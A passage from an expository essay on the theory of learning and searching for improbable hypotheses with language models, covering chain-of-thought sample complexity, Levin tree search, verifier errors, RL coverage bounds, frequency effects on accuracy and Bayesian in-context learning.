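Other researchers have proved much more encouraging results about learning from chains of thought. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how many training examples a learner needs. In their setup, an unknown rule from a known class generates T tokens one at a time, and the last token is the answer. They measure the complexity of the class by its VC dimension D, which is the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

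The number of training examples may have to grow as D × T if training shows only the final answers, but D × log T is enough if it shows the whole trace. With D = 100 and T = 1,000, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples with final answers only and about 1,000 with whole traces. Whole traces reduce the number needed because the same rule produces every token, so each trace provides many examples of that rule. They can also make the learner's computation easier, as they do for the single threshold neuron described earlier and for any class in which a learner can efficiently find a rule that fits given next-token examples.

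Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removes even the log T factor. He proves that learning to reproduce entire traces takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than the worst-case bound for learning the rule for a single next token. This is surprising because one wrong token makes the whole trace count as wrong.

These theorems are compatible with the TC⁰ barrier because they require less of the learned model. The test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, and Joshi and colleagues also fix the length of the trace. Li's proof that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on trace length doesn't establish that a model trained on short traces can generalize to long ones. Both results also assume that the target rule belongs to the class and allow any learning method, so they leave open whether gradient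 descent on a transformer would succeed too.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent on a one-layer transformer with no position encoding that tracks a changing state. Each problem is a chain of statements such as "b = +a" and "c = −b" with a starting value for a, and the model works out the variables one by one. In some versions of the task, only one action leads from any given state to any other, just as only one rotation of a six-position dial takes it from position 1 to position 3. A model trained on such problems at a fixed short length generalizes to much longer ones.

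Permutations of five objects are harder, because 24 of the 120 permutations move an object from position 1 to position 3. This ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant statements, and the model generalizes only to a constant multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues prove that each stage of further training on the model's own traces can double the solvable length, up to the maximum their setting allows. If a widely held conjecture is true, the permutation task lies outside TC⁰, so this result seems to contradict the barrier.

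The difference comes from the vocabulary, because in this task every intermediate state has its own variable name and the number of names grows with the problem. Kraus and colleagues point out that these names identify individual steps, much as signposts identify cells. In a chain like the one above, each variable also receives only one value, so the model never has to choose the latest value.

### The globality barrier

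An earlier result concerns tasks that are hard to learn even at a fixed length. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that together give some usable information about the answer. The learner also gets the overall count of each token for free. In symbols, it is the smallest size of a set S of positions for which the mutual information

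I(X[S], P̂; Y)

shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in the input length. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂ for the token counts and Y for the answer.

The paper's main example is a graph with 2n points that forms either one large ring or two separate rings of n points each. The task is to determine whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look statistically the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n, and a learner that detects only small patterns gets no signal that it is making progress. By contrast, on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, apparently by using shortcuts such as the number of links at each point.

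Abbe and colleagues found that the training needed for the ring task grew roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn it within 100,000 steps once n reached 7. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove, under technical assumptions, that gradient descent fails on a variant with three rings, although a transformer with a polynomially long scratchpad could express the solution. The theorem assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't directly cover a model that has already learned useful operations from other data.

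A scratchpad helps only if training includes examples of what to write in it. Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to show that the barrier remains when the model has a scratchpad without such examples. If the examples break the task into steps that each depend on a few tokens, transformers can learn it efficiently. Abbe and colleagues also designed an inductive scratchpad, in which the model works out each new state from the previous state and the original question. With it, models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits generalized to 18 digits, and models using another format generalized from 4 digits to 26. On parity, models generalized from 30 bits to between 50 and 55.

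### Carrying out a rule that the prompt supplies

A model may still fail to carry out a hypothesis even when the prompt states it in full. Petty, Hu and colleagues test this in *RELIC* with grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings. A rule such as S → A B replaces the symbol S with A followed by B, while C → t43 replaces C with a finished word. The prompt contains a complete grammar and a string, and the model has to say whether the grammar can produce the string. The model is given every rule but must work out which ones to combine and in what order.

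The researchers randomly generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each of these two kinds, and strings of up to 50 words. In a balanced test, half the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores 50%. They ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, balanced between yes and no |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
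| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. As the number of rules that combine symbols approached 500, every model, including o3, fell to about chance or below. The strings the grammar could not produce were random sequences of words, which are easier to reject than strings with one small error. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer models.

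A transformer with a chain of thought is expressive enough to do the task, but the chain may have to be very long. Standard methods take time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string length. For 500 rules and a 50-word string, that is 62.5 million steps, ignoring constants, so the hardest problems may have required more tokens than the models were allowed. But the models' token use peaked at around a tenth of the limit, then fell as the strings got longer.

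Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from superficial features, such as the string's length. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so their similar pattern of token use is the only evidence that they also switched to guessing.

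Gemini's perfect score on the rules of a universal machine doesn't contradict these failures, because an outside loop organised that computation. A model that reads a grammar has to organise the whole computation itself, and it may fail to do so even if it carries out each step reliably.

Petty and colleagues also trained the two Gemma models on grammars and strings labeled only with the correct "yes" or "no", and found no statistically significant improvement. They suggest training on full derivations or exhaustive searches instead, which would give the models the kind of visible trace that makes learning easier in the theorems of Joshi and colleagues.

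## What it costs to find an improbable hypothesis

When the prompt doesn't supply a rule, the model has to propose one. The computation needed to find the right rule depends first on how probable that rule is under the model. It also depends on the order in which the search tries candidates, whether a verifier can check unfinished candidates, and how often the verifier is wrong.

### Repeated attempts

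If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt finds the rule with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. For a 95% chance of success, this must fall to 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the search takes about 3/p attempts. A rule with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts, since 1,000 attempts give only a 63% chance of success.

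The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from failure. If n attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n, because a rule with that probability produces n failures in a row 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, p might still be 0.3%, and another 1,000 attempts would then include at least one success 95% of the time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that n samples rarely include a success whose probability is far below 1/n. For the four-operation rule, establishing that the probability is as low as 2^-40 would take about 3.3 trillion failures.

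These formulas require independent attempts. A program that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer every time, so running it again doesn't help.

Benchmarks report pass@k averaged over many problems, so the score doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across them. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first scores 99.9% while the second still scores 50%.

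Dragoi and colleagues also object that a high pass@k may reflect guessing. In one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. A random guesser would have about a 97% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in just 100 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the fraction of problems that a model gets right in at least a share τ of its attempts. The objection is strong for short numerical answers but much weaker for a long proof that passes a proof checker, because such a proof is very hard to guess.

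### Why a positive probability says little about cost

A language model computes a score z for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

An exponential is always positive, so every permitted string has a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. But the expected number of attempts needed to sample a string with probability p is 1/p, which can be arbitrarily large. If a model assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens at every position, it would write any given 100-token answer with a probability of about 10^-470, and no feasible amount of sampling would produce that answer.

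Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible only if the probability of a correct answer exceeds a stated threshold. They calculate that probability with the decoding settings in use, which matters because truncated decoding can reduce it to exactly zero. With 1,024 equally probable operations at each place of the four-operation rule, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps 973 and discards 51. If it breaks ties arbitrarily, it has about an 18% chance of discarding at least one of the four operations the rule needs. In that case, no number of samples will produce the rule, even though the weights haven't changed.

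A systematic search can also miss a solution that has positive probability. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample for a search that always extends the most probable unfinished sequence. There are two possible first steps, each with probability 1/2. The first leads to an endless path with only one possible continuation at each point, so the path's probability stays at 1/2. The search follows this path forever and never tries a solution with probability 1/4 that lies beyond the other first step. A chain of thought that never ends could trap a search in the same way.

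### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin published a method in 1973 that avoids this trap by also taking running time into account. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the computing time, in a code where the shares add up to at most 1. Whenever a program outputs a candidate solution, the method checks it. If a program of ℓ bits needs T steps to find a solution and have it checked, the whole search takes about

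T / 2^−ℓ = 2^ℓ × T

The share acts as a prior probability, so the search time is the program's running time divided by its prior probability. A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps takes about a trillion steps to find.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state that on every input x, the universal search takes at most 2^ℓ(A) times as long as any specialised solver A, where ℓ(A) is the length of A's description. This factor does not depend on x, so even the best solver for a kind of problem is faster by at most a constant factor, though that constant can be enormous. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also notes that the method is effective only when checking a candidate is fast.

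Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) measures the difficulty of finding a solution as the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of the time needed to run the program and check the result. The search covers every solution of difficulty up to k in time 2^k, so each bit that the programming language wastes doubles the search time. Human brains evolved for moving through trees, yet they have proved Fermat's theorem, so Levin thinks they must have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in, though he admits this is only a feeling. It is an open question whether every algorithm for such a search problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of inputs.

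If Levin is right about people, good priors for mathematics exist, but a particular trained model may not have one. Achille and Soatto describe the most that training could contribute. Let K(h) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a solution h, and K(h | D) the length of the shortest such program that can also read the training data D. They prove that the maximum speed-up from training satisfies

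log₂(speed-up) = K(h) − K(h | D)

up to small terms. For a solution that takes 40 bits to describe from scratch and 10 bits given the data, training could make the search up to 2³⁰ times faster. With a perfect verifier and unlimited time, a solver would need no training, because it could try every possible answer. In this account, the benefit of learning is the time it saves. The theorem can't predict the speed-up for an actual model, because no program can compute K in general and real training may extract much less from the data than the ideal.

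### Searching through partial answers

Orseau and colleagues adapted Levin's idea to a tree of partial answers. Each node of the tree is a sequence of steps, and a policy gives the probability of each possible next step. A language model can serve as the policy. Their Levin tree search always expands the unexpanded node n with the lowest cost

d(n) / π(n)

where d(n) is the number of steps taken so far and π(n) is the product of their probabilities. In the counterexample, a solution two steps deep with probability 1/4 has a cost of 8. Points on the endless path cost 2d, so the search leaves that path after about four steps.

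Levin tree search expands at most d(n)/π(n) nodes before it reaches a solution n, where d(n) is the depth of n and π(n) is its probability under the policy. Let c be the smallest such ratio among the solutions. Every leaf of the tree searched so far has a ratio of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most c. The number of nodes is at most the sum of these depths, so it is also at most c. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound on the number of expansions, so significant improvements have to come from a better policy or from information that the policy lacks.

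Levin tree search was tested on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, with a neural network as the policy. Sampling one sequence of moves per level from the network solved 67% of the levels, and sampling up to 200 solved 88%. Levin tree search solved them all, with about 6.6 million node expansions in total. Without the network's guidance, and with a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, it solved only 9%. Mixing 1% of random choice into the network's probabilities reduced the total to 5 million, apparently because it raised the probability of a necessary move in the few cases where the network had put it close to zero.

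Sampling works better when there are many solutions. The expected number of nodes it expands is at most the maximum length of an attempt divided by the combined probability of all solutions within that length. For example, if a binary tree has 2^(d−1) solutions at depth d, each with probability 2^−d, their combined probability is 1/2, so sampling needs about two attempts. Levin tree search needs at least 2^d expansions, because each solution is individually improbable.

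*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to language models with a limited number of queries. Each node is a "thought", a piece of reasoning, and the guarantee still holds. The method doesn't help with the four-operation rule, because all 2⁴⁰ complete rules are equally probable and no order of search is better than another. The bound is 4 × 2⁴⁰ expansions.

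### Checking each step

If a verifier can check only the finished rule and answers only "right" or "wrong", a search by sampling needs 2⁴⁰ attempts on average, or about 1.1 trillion. Now suppose that it can check each operation on its own and that the search keeps every operation that passes. Finding the first operation takes 1,024 proposals on average, and so does each of the other three:

4 × 1,024 = 4,096

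The total work is now the sum of the work for each step rather than the product. But the puzzle gives only starting and finished lists, so a search could not check "double every number" separately from the other steps. Someone would have to supply the intermediate lists or find another way to test an unfinished rule.

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) analyses weaker hints, called clues. A search recognises a clue only on reaching it, and the clue may be misleading. The paper's example is a binary tree of depth 100 with one solution among its 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. At depth 50 there are 1,000 clues, and the solution lies below one of them. Finding all the clues and then exploring below each one takes about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ node visits, or roughly 2⁶¹. Ordinary Levin tree search can't use the clues and needs at least 2⁹⁹ visits in the worst case.

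Their new algorithm in effect starts a Levin tree search from every node it visits and divides its effort among these searches by weight. The weights can favour searches that start from clues, such as a promising lemma in a proof. If the original search takes time T, a search with q well-placed restarting points takes time proportional to q × T^(1/q) in the best case. With T = 2⁴⁰ and q = 4, this is 4,096 again, ignoring constants.

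Misleading clues reduce the saving. Orseau and colleagues prove that in trees of this kind, with *q* clues, counting both misleading ones and those on the path to the solution, and a gap of up to *a* steps between one clue and the next, every algorithm must visit at least (*q* + 1) × 2^(*a*−1) nodes on average. A step check that approves many wrong beginnings can therefore cancel the benefit. With suitable weights, however, the new algorithm is at most a logarithmic factor slower than the bound for ordinary Levin tree search. Orseau and colleagues leave open how to learn good weights from data.

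Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, argue that models should learn to search in this way. They attribute the failures of existing training and search methods partly to training on chains of thought that contain no search, and partly to inference compute that grows exponentially. They propose the Diligent Learner, which explores one line of reasoning at a time, has a validator check it, and backtracks when the validator rejects it. They prove, under two assumptions that they call mild and realistic, that the Diligent Learner learns efficiently from chains of thought where existing methods do not.

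The result depends on the model proposing a correct next step often enough. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) calls this probability γ and measures it on the task of reconstructing circuits that compute with bits, which gets harder with every step. As depth increased, γ fell faster than linearly for small language models and less severely for frontier models. The four-operation example keeps γ at 1/1,024 throughout. If γ halved after each step instead, four steps would take 15,360 proposals on average, and a rule with 20 steps would take about a billion. Checking each step therefore keeps the number of proposals manageable in a long search only if γ doesn't shrink much along the way.

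Reinforcement learning may be able to find the right steps even when a verifier checks only the final output. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyse this case in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, using a simplified model that already has the individual operations and must learn which to use at each step. On average, training reinforces an operation at a given step if the model is more likely to succeed when it uses that operation there than when it doesn't. If every correct operation has a clear advantage of this kind, the number of training iterations grows only with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training may need exponential time or settle on a wrong sequence. But their procedure resamples each prompt until an attempt passes, and the number of iterations doesn't include these repeated attempts. For the four-operation rule,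 finding a success would again take about a trillion attempts at the start of training.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A search for a rare hypothesis gives the verifier many chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose the verifier for complete four-operation rules always accepts the right rule but also accepts one wrong rule in a million. On each attempt, the probability of accepting the right rule is 2^-40, or about 9 × 10^-13, and the probability of accepting a wrong one is about 10^-6. The share of accepted rules that are right is

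2^-40 / (2^-40 + 10^-6) ≈ 1/1,100,000

The search would typically stop at a wrong rule after about a million attempts, which makes it seem to take about a million times less work than it really does.

In the puzzle, the verifier is the set of example lists, and it makes a mistake when a wrong rule fits all of them. A false-positive rate of one in a million means about 1.1 million wrong rules fit. Checking the same examples again would accept the same rules, but new examples could eliminate the wrong ones. If one wrong rule in a million also fit a second set, independently of the first, about 48% of the rules that fit both would be right. A third such set would raise this to nearly 100%.

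Checking each operation reduces this problem too. At the same false-positive rate, each check has to exclude only 1,023 wrong operations, and the first operation it accepts is right about 99.9% of the time. The chance that all four are right is about 99.6%.

A verifier can also wrongly reject the right rule. If it does so at random half the time, the search takes twice as long on average. If it always does so, perhaps because the expected answer contains an error, the search will never succeed, however long it runs.

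A verifier that checks only the final answer may also accept bad reasoning. As Barzilai and colleagues point out, several chains of thought can lead to the same accepted answer, and a later step may compensate for an earlier mistake. This may not matter to someone who wants only the answer, but if the hypothesis of interest is the method in the chain, checking the answer tests that method only indirectly.

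### How a chain of thought changes the probability

Let z stand for a chain of thought and h for the hypothesis that the model states at the end. The probability of h for a model that reasons first is a sum over all possible chains:

p(h | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(h | z, x)

Each term is the probability that the model writes the chain times the probability that it then states h. A direct answer corresponds to an empty chain, so h may be very improbable as a direct answer but likely after reasoning.

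For the four-operation rule, let 2^-40 be the probability when the model answers immediately. Suppose that one chain in 20 notes that the finished list is half as long as the original and that its numbers keep rising, which suggests "keep every second entry" and "running totals". If the model then names the whole rule with probability 1/50, these chains alone contribute

1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000

About 3,000 attempts would then give a 95% chance of success, compared with 3.3 trillion for direct answers. These numbers are invented, like the others in this example, but they show that a few useful observations can matter more than a huge increase in sampling.

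Achille and Soatto give the example of a model finding the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. In its chain of thought, the model uses the rational root theorem to narrow the possible rational zeros to 32 numbers. It tries 1 and −1, which fail, and then finds that 2 is a zero. Dividing by x − 2 leaves a quadratic with zeros at 5 and −12, so the answer is 5. Each step makes the next one easier to get right, and the model checks each candidate by substituting it into the polynomial before going on.

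A chain can greatly change the probability of the answer even though it contains no new information about the problem. A transformer that answers immediately can't work out all the consequences of the question in its fixed number of layers, so the extra computation in a chain can help. An ideal reasoner who already knew those consequences would gain nothing from the chain. Reasoning can also lower the probability of h, for example if most chains start with a plausible mistake and build on it.

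The sum may include many chains that are each extremely improbable. Sampling benefits from their combined probability, as in the tree with many solutions, but a search that ranks individual chains may not.

### Coverage and the limits of clever search

Reinforcement learning could make a rare hypothesis more probable, but first it has to find examples of success. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much of this cost a clever algorithm can avoid. In their framework, an algorithm samples responses from a model and learns their rewards from a verifier. It has to produce a policy with nearly the best possible average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The parameter β sets the strength of this penalty. The coverage coefficient compares the best policy, π*, with the base model, π_ref:

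C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

C is roughly the number of responses one would have to sample from the base model to get a high reward by chance. If the best policy almost always writes the four-operation rule, C is about 2⁴⁰.

Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in this framework needs a number of samples of at least the order of

min{C, e^(R/β)}

where R is the maximum reward. The second term reflects the penalty, because the best policy can multiply the probability of a response by at most e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. The required search is then short, but even the best policy would write the four-operation rule only about once in 50 million attempts. Making it likely would require a β of about 1/28 or less, and the lower bound would then be close to 2⁴⁰.

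This bound is more general than Chen and colleagues' result on Best-of-N sampling because it covers every way of choosing samples and using rewards within the framework. It holds even if the algorithm can sample from any fine-tuned version of the model.

However, an algorithm that deliberately explores can use few reward queries even when coverage is poor, because the number it needs depends on the number of features it learns from and the required accuracy rather than on coverage. This helps when each check means running a slow proof checker or asking an expert. But the algorithm may still have to generate an enormous number of responses to decide which ones to check.

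Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and runs in time polynomial in C. It uses extra samples from the base model to narrow down the responses worth exploring. They prove that changing only the training objective cannot give the same guarantee. A further assumption is that a weighted sum of known features gives the value of an unfinished response. The learner can then find out which beginnings are promising, much as it could with a step check, and exploring one token at a time requires coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. If each operation in the puzzle were one token, the relevant ratio would fall from about 2⁴⁰ to about 1,024.

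The theory concerns a simple class of policies that adjust the base model through a fixed set of features. This class includes language models in which training changes only the last layer, and there is some evidence that fine-tuning whole networks can behave similarly. The lower bound also assumes that the algorithm learns about the model only by sampling from it. The bound therefore wouldn't apply to an ordinary program that worked backwards from the finished lists, and such a program might find the four-operation rule much faster.

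## How training lowers a hypothesis's probability and evidence in the prompt raises it

The amount of computation a search needs depends on the hypothesis's initial probability, which in turn depends largely on how often the hypothesis appears in the training texts. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log-loss, the average of −log π(x) over the training texts x, where π(x) is the probability the network assigns to x. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loss is lowest when π(x) equals the share of the training texts that are x, provided the network can represent that distribution.

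Suppose 10,000 training texts begin like a certain prompt, and 9,999 of them go on to use a familiar rule while one uses an unusual rule. The best possible model gives the unusual rule a probability of 1/10,000 after that prompt. A model that gives it 1/1,000,000 instead has an average loss only about 0.0004 higher (using natural logarithms), so training does little to correct the mistake. But finding the rule by sampling from that model would take 100 times as many attempts.

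Training lowers the probability of an unusual rule relative to familiar alternatives, but it usually raises the rule's absolute probability, because an untrained network would almost never write a coherent sentence. Trained networks also generalise, so a rule that never appears in the training data can still be probable enough to be useful.

### Equally hard tasks with different probabilities

To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment needs tasks that are equally hard but not equally common. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of three is well known because Julius Caesar used it. A shift of two is no harder but much rarer. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 which shift to undo and gave it a worked example. It decoded 76% of the sentences with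 a shift of three and 2% of those with a shift of two.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | shift of 3 | 76% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | first letters | 76% | second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical | 80% | reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending | 82% | descending | 80% |

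The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often, so sorting numbers serves as a control. Accuracy fell only when one version of a task was rarer than the other, so it did not fall for sorting numbers.

The probability of the answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

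P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one output fits a given cipher text, so the first factor, fit, would be enough if the model estimated it perfectly. Because its estimate is imperfect, several outputs remain plausible, and the second factor, how common each output is, also affects which one the model produces. If the correct decoding seems to fit 90 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times as common, the wrong one comes out about 11 times as probable. In one test, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The researchers claim only that the model's errors should look as if it computed the two factors, not that it actually does so.

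Experiments on altered versions of familiar tasks gave the same result. McCoy and colleagues describe work from the same year in which Wu and co-authors (a different group from the one behind *The Invisible Leash*) asked models, for example, to execute Python code as if the language numbered list items from one instead of zero. The models reliably did worse on the altered versions.

These results concern models from 2023 answering directly, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for such models, not impossible. The prompts also stated the rule, so the tests measure how probability affects carrying out a rule but give no direct evidence about proposing one.

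A chain of thought removes much of the accuracy gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The accuracy gap returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with *i*. On shift ciphers, accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

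### Weighing every program

Evidence in the prompt can work against a low prior. Bayesian updating says by how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the rule is right / its probability if the rule is wrong)

An observation that is twice as probable under the rule as under its rivals doubles the odds. The formula assumes that the reasoner already has a list of possible rules with a probability for each. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that contains every computable hypothesis. His method, Solomonoff induction, imagines feeding random bits to a universal machine U as its program. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so the probability that the machine's output begins with x is

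M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Short programs dominate the sum, since a 10-bit program has about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one. To predict the next symbol, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

This predictor learns fast. If an N-bit program generates the data and the predictor always chooses the symbol with more weight behind it, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2^−N, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence is. For data from a random source μ, Grau-Moya and colleagues show that the total squared error in the predictions (measured on the square roots of the probabilities) is at most K(μ)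 ln 2, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. For a 40-bit source, the total is at most about 28, even over an infinite sequence.

No computer can run the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever print another symbol.

### Forty observations or a trillion proposals

The four-operation rule has a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. An ideal Bayesian doubles the rule's odds after each independent observation that is twice as probable if the rule is right as if it is wrong. Forty such observations multiply the odds by 2⁴⁰, which makes them about even. Ten more raise them to about 1,000 to one in favour.

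A searcher with the same prior has to write the rule down before any observation can support it. If the evidence doesn't influence which rules the searcher proposes, finding the rule takes 2⁴⁰ proposals on average.

| Prior probability | Observations needed for even odds | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2^-20 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 2^-40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

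The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of proposals grows with 1/p itself. The ideal Bayesian needs only 40 observations because it keeps a running score for every rule from the start. A naive implementation would check 2⁴⁰ rules against each of 40 observations, which is about 44 trillion checks. The theory of ideal inference covers the number of observations needed but not this computation.

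In the puzzle, two independent sets of example lists can raise the probability of the right rule to about one half, as in the earlier calculation of verifier errors. A searcher who has both sets knows enough to recognise the rule but still has to come up with it.

A language model may therefore be closer to the ideal Bayesian or to the searcher, depending on how evidence in its prompt changes its proposals. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If in-context learning matched ideal updating over all 2⁴⁰ rules, the model would propose the right rule in about half its attempts after 40 such observations, and the search would end almost at once. If the model updates only over a small set of familiar rules, the observations may not make it any more likely to propose the four-operation rule.

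### Averaging over the tasks in the training data

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, prove that an idealised language model would behave like the Bayesian. In their setup, each training document illustrates one hidden task θ, drawn from a prior π, through a series of worked examples. With unlimited documents and a network able to represent the true distribution, the trained model answers a new question z by averaging over tasks:

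P(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | z, θ) π(θ | prompt) dθ

The worked examples in the prompt turn the prior π(θ) into the posterior π(θ | prompt). Hu and colleagues also bound the error that remains after n examples. For a finite set of tasks, and leaving out some factors that don't depend on n, the error is at most of the order of

π(θ*)^(−1/2) × W × e^(−λn) + pretraining error

Here θ* is the true task, W is the number of tasks that would give different answers, and λ measures how easily one example distinguishes the true task from the closest of those tasks.

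With π(θ*) = 2^-40, W = 2⁴⁰ and λ = 1/2, about 83 examples cancel the first two factors. If the task were a million times more probable, with everything else unchanged, about 69 would be enough. A prior a million times lower therefore requires only 14 extra examples, because the number needed grows logarithmically as the prior falls, as it does for the ideal Bayesian.

The theorem requires the true task to have a positive prior. The averaging follows from the assumption of perfect pretraining, and the theorem doesn't show how a network of practical size could average over a trillion rules. Hu and colleagues do show that attention can approximate the average in a special case where each reasoning step is a linear function of features of the earlier steps. In that case, a formula replaces the enumeration of rules.

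Actual models depart from the Bayesian ideal. Falck and co-authors reported that models such as GPT-3.5 fail a test that any Bayesian predictor should pass. The test is roughly that reordering the examples shouldn't change the predictions much. Hu and colleagues reply that their theorem assumes training data generated by their statistical model, which commercial systems may not have had. The test results therefore don't refute the theorem, but we also can't use the theorem to judge how well a commercial system updates.

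In their own experiment, GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of evidence in the prompt. The model had to solve equations such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", in which each city stands for its longitude. Given ten solved examples without working, it got 59.5% right. Examples with full working raised this to 81.5%, since the working reveals the hidden rule. When the working consisted of true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, accuracy fell to 2.5%.

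In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-3.5 coin flips that followed a repeating pattern and asked it whether the process was random. As the sequence got longer, the model's answer switched abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". They take this as evidence that the model selects a single hypothesis instead of averaging over many. Such a model would be more like a searcher, because evidence for a rule would not affect its predictions until that rule became the leading one.

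However, an abrupt switch is weak evidence against averaging, because an exact Bayesian could switch just as quickly. Each further flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin, so exact updating raises the pattern's probability from 1% to 99% within about 13 flips.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks directly to perform Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. With unlimited data, running time and network capacity, the best predictor for such data is a version of Solomonoff induction.

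The trained networks predicted the outputs better than a loose benchmark calculated from the programs' lengths, and larger networks did better. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on this data also gained a little accuracy on separate algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

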